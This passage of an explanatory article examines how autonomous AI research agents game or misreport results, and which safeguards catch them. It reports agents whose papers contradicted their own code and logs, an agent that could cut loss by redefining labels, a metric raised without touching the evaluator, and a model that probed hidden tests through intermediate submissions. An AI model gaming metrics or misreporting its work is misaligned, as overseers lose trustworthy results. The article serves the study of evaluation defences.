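| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the papers, Claude Code's matched the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When reviewers also had the code and logs, scores fell and the gap between Claude Code and Codex nearly closed. Codex's papers were less ambitious but far more accurate. The reviewers and their guidelines also changed, so the fall in scores doesn't measure the effect of access alone. The contradictions between the papers and their files are stronger evidence, because people compared the numbers in each paper with the files behind them.

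The automated reviewer that saw only the paper was a poor judge to begin with. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points above. A loop that used such a reviewer's scores would reward good presentation.

An honestly reported experiment could still be weak. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of Codex's papers underpowered, meaning they relied on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or one random seed. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per attempt, but spent the least time overall, and 82% of its papers were underpowered. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

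*Beyond the Text* (2026) points out that an agent that repeatedly revises its code, settings and manuscript can accidentally make them inconsistent. Accidental mismatches affect a loop in much the same way as deliberate ones, because a false explanation in the feedback memory misleads the next attempt either way.

### Offline scores and live users

For a recommendation system, even a correctly measured score is a substitute for what the company wants. The score comes from logged data, but the company's aim is to serve people who haven't yet seen the new recommendations. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube divides the work between two agents. An offline agent runs every five minutes, proposing changes to a ranking model and scoring them on logged data. An online agent ranks the candidates once a day and sends the best to live tests, where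 some users get the changed model and others the existing one. Live results take days or weeks, and both agents can use them in later decisions.

The offline agent compares models by their loss when it changes the optimiser or the architecture. It can't do this when it changes the reward, which defines what the model should predict, because some definitions are easier to predict than others. If a label is true for half of all videos, a model that has learned only that proportion has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If the label is true for 1% of videos, a model that has learned only that proportion has a loss of 0.06. An agent judged by the model's loss could therefore cut it by a factor of about twelve by redefining the label, even though the model had become no better at telling which videos the label applies to.

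For new rewards, YouTube uses a separate measure, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches. This prevents the trick with the label, but long watches are still only a sign of satisfaction.

The live tests gave small gains. The table lists four of the changes, with 95% confidence intervals. A surface is one part of the site, such as the page where people watch videos:

| Change | Effect across YouTube | Effect on the surface |
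|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Gated layers | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined activation function | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |

The refined activation function helped on the surface (the part of YouTube) where it was launched but had no detectable benefit for the site as a whole. Viewers may have moved there from other parts of the site, which measuring that surface alone would not reveal. Of the nine launches that Wang and colleagues list for two surfaces, eight clearly improved the surface metric and six clearly improved the site-wide one.

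These figures show that offline search can find changes that work for real users. The paper doesn't report how many offline winners failed in live tests, so we can't tell how often the search succeeds. Some must have failed, because the offline agent is instructed to avoid directions that looked good on logged data but didn't help users. A count of those failures would be the best available measure of how far the offline score can be trusted.

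One of the successful systems tuned four settings of an existing reward using only live tests, with no offline score. In two weeks it improved both metrics, which engineers had tried to do for months. But live testing is slow, and if a company tests many changes, a few useless ones will pass by chance.

### What each safeguard covers

No single safeguard deals with a flawed metric, rule-breaking and misreporting together:

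| Safeguard | Flawed metric | Rule-breaking | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator the agent can't edit | No | Prevents changes to the scoring code | Secures the number, not its explanation |
| Hidden data | No | Prevents use of the answers, unless they leak | Exposes gains that don't carry over |
| Secondary metrics | Partly | Occasionally, through odd results | No |
| Code review | Sometimes | Yes, if the reviewer knows the task | Yes, where code and claims differ |
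| Independent full retraining | Only bias from short runs | Lucky machines and some timing tricks | Exposes gains from reruns |

The most basic of these safeguards is locking the evaluator. In autoresearch the lock is only a written instruction, whereas *RewardHackingAgents* can compute the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code outside the agent's workspace. Chandran and colleagues' agent raised weighted coherence by changing the codebook size, without touching the evaluator, so their claim that a fixed evaluator prevents the agent from gaming the metric is too strong.

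*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) explains why technical barriers don't stop every hack. A general hack, such as editing the grader or inventing a results file, would work on almost any task, so the same barriers can stop it everywhere. A task-specific hack exploits how one task measures success, and recognising it requires knowing what real progress on that task looks like. For example, Fulcrum had to change its timer to include preparation time, a fix that would be irrelevant to a test of accuracy.

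Hidden data protect against leakage only if the agent can't reach them indirectly. In *BAITBENCH*, the test labels sit in the agent's own folder because the scoring script needs them, and only an instruction forbids the agent to use them. Moving the scoring to another machine puts the labels out of the agent's direct reach, but that may not be enough. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Returning fewer results from the evaluator limits such leaks but also gives the agent less feedback. Hidden data also don't fix a flawed metric. For example, putting each book in its own cluster would score just as well on books the agent had never seen.

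Secondary metrics are the only safeguard in the table aimed mainly at flawed metrics. They work best as limits, such as a minimum median cluster size, because in a weighted sum an agent can make up for a loss in one part with a gain in another. YouTube's online agent, for example, has to keep some measures within fixed bounds. But somebody has to foresee what might go wrong, and Amazon added its usability measure only after the clusters had collapsed.

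Code review can find problems nobody foresaw. It reduced Fable's apparent gain on CIFAR-10 and exposed the contradictions in ResearchArena. ResearchArena's reviewing agents had read-only access to the files, so they could not alter the evidence. Reviewers can still miss problems, particularly coding errors that leave the program running normally. *Beyond the Text* also notes that a project's paper and code can agree perfectly even when the experimental design is bad.

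In independent full retraining, someone other than the agent trains the final network from its code, for the full length and with new seeds. This corrects for reruns and lucky hardware, and it removes the bias of one-epoch scores. Fulcrum ran its final programs 200 times, compared with 4 to 16 times during the search. If the code trains on the evaluation images, however, retraining reproduces the inflated score, so the final test also needs new data. Confirming the agent's explanation for a higher score requires a second run without the change that supposedly caused the gain.

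Rerunning a paper's code can reveal discrepancies that don't show up in its text. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes ARATEST, a system in which agents rerun the original code behind research claims. In one case, the paper being checked stated a temperature setting that its released code did not use. ARATEST recorded this as inconclusive because no rule set in advance covered it. *From Prose to Properties* also warns that a passing result doesn't certify a claim.

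Outsiders can do such checks only if developers publish enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 research-agent systems and found that 83% had published code, but only 38% had published random seeds or records of their runs. For two thirds of the systems, the developers stated how many attempts were made and how the result was chosen. For the remaining third, a reader can't tell whether a reported score came from the first attempt or the thousandth. An evaluator could solve this by recording every run itself and publishing the count with the score, since the agent then couldn't leave out reruns.
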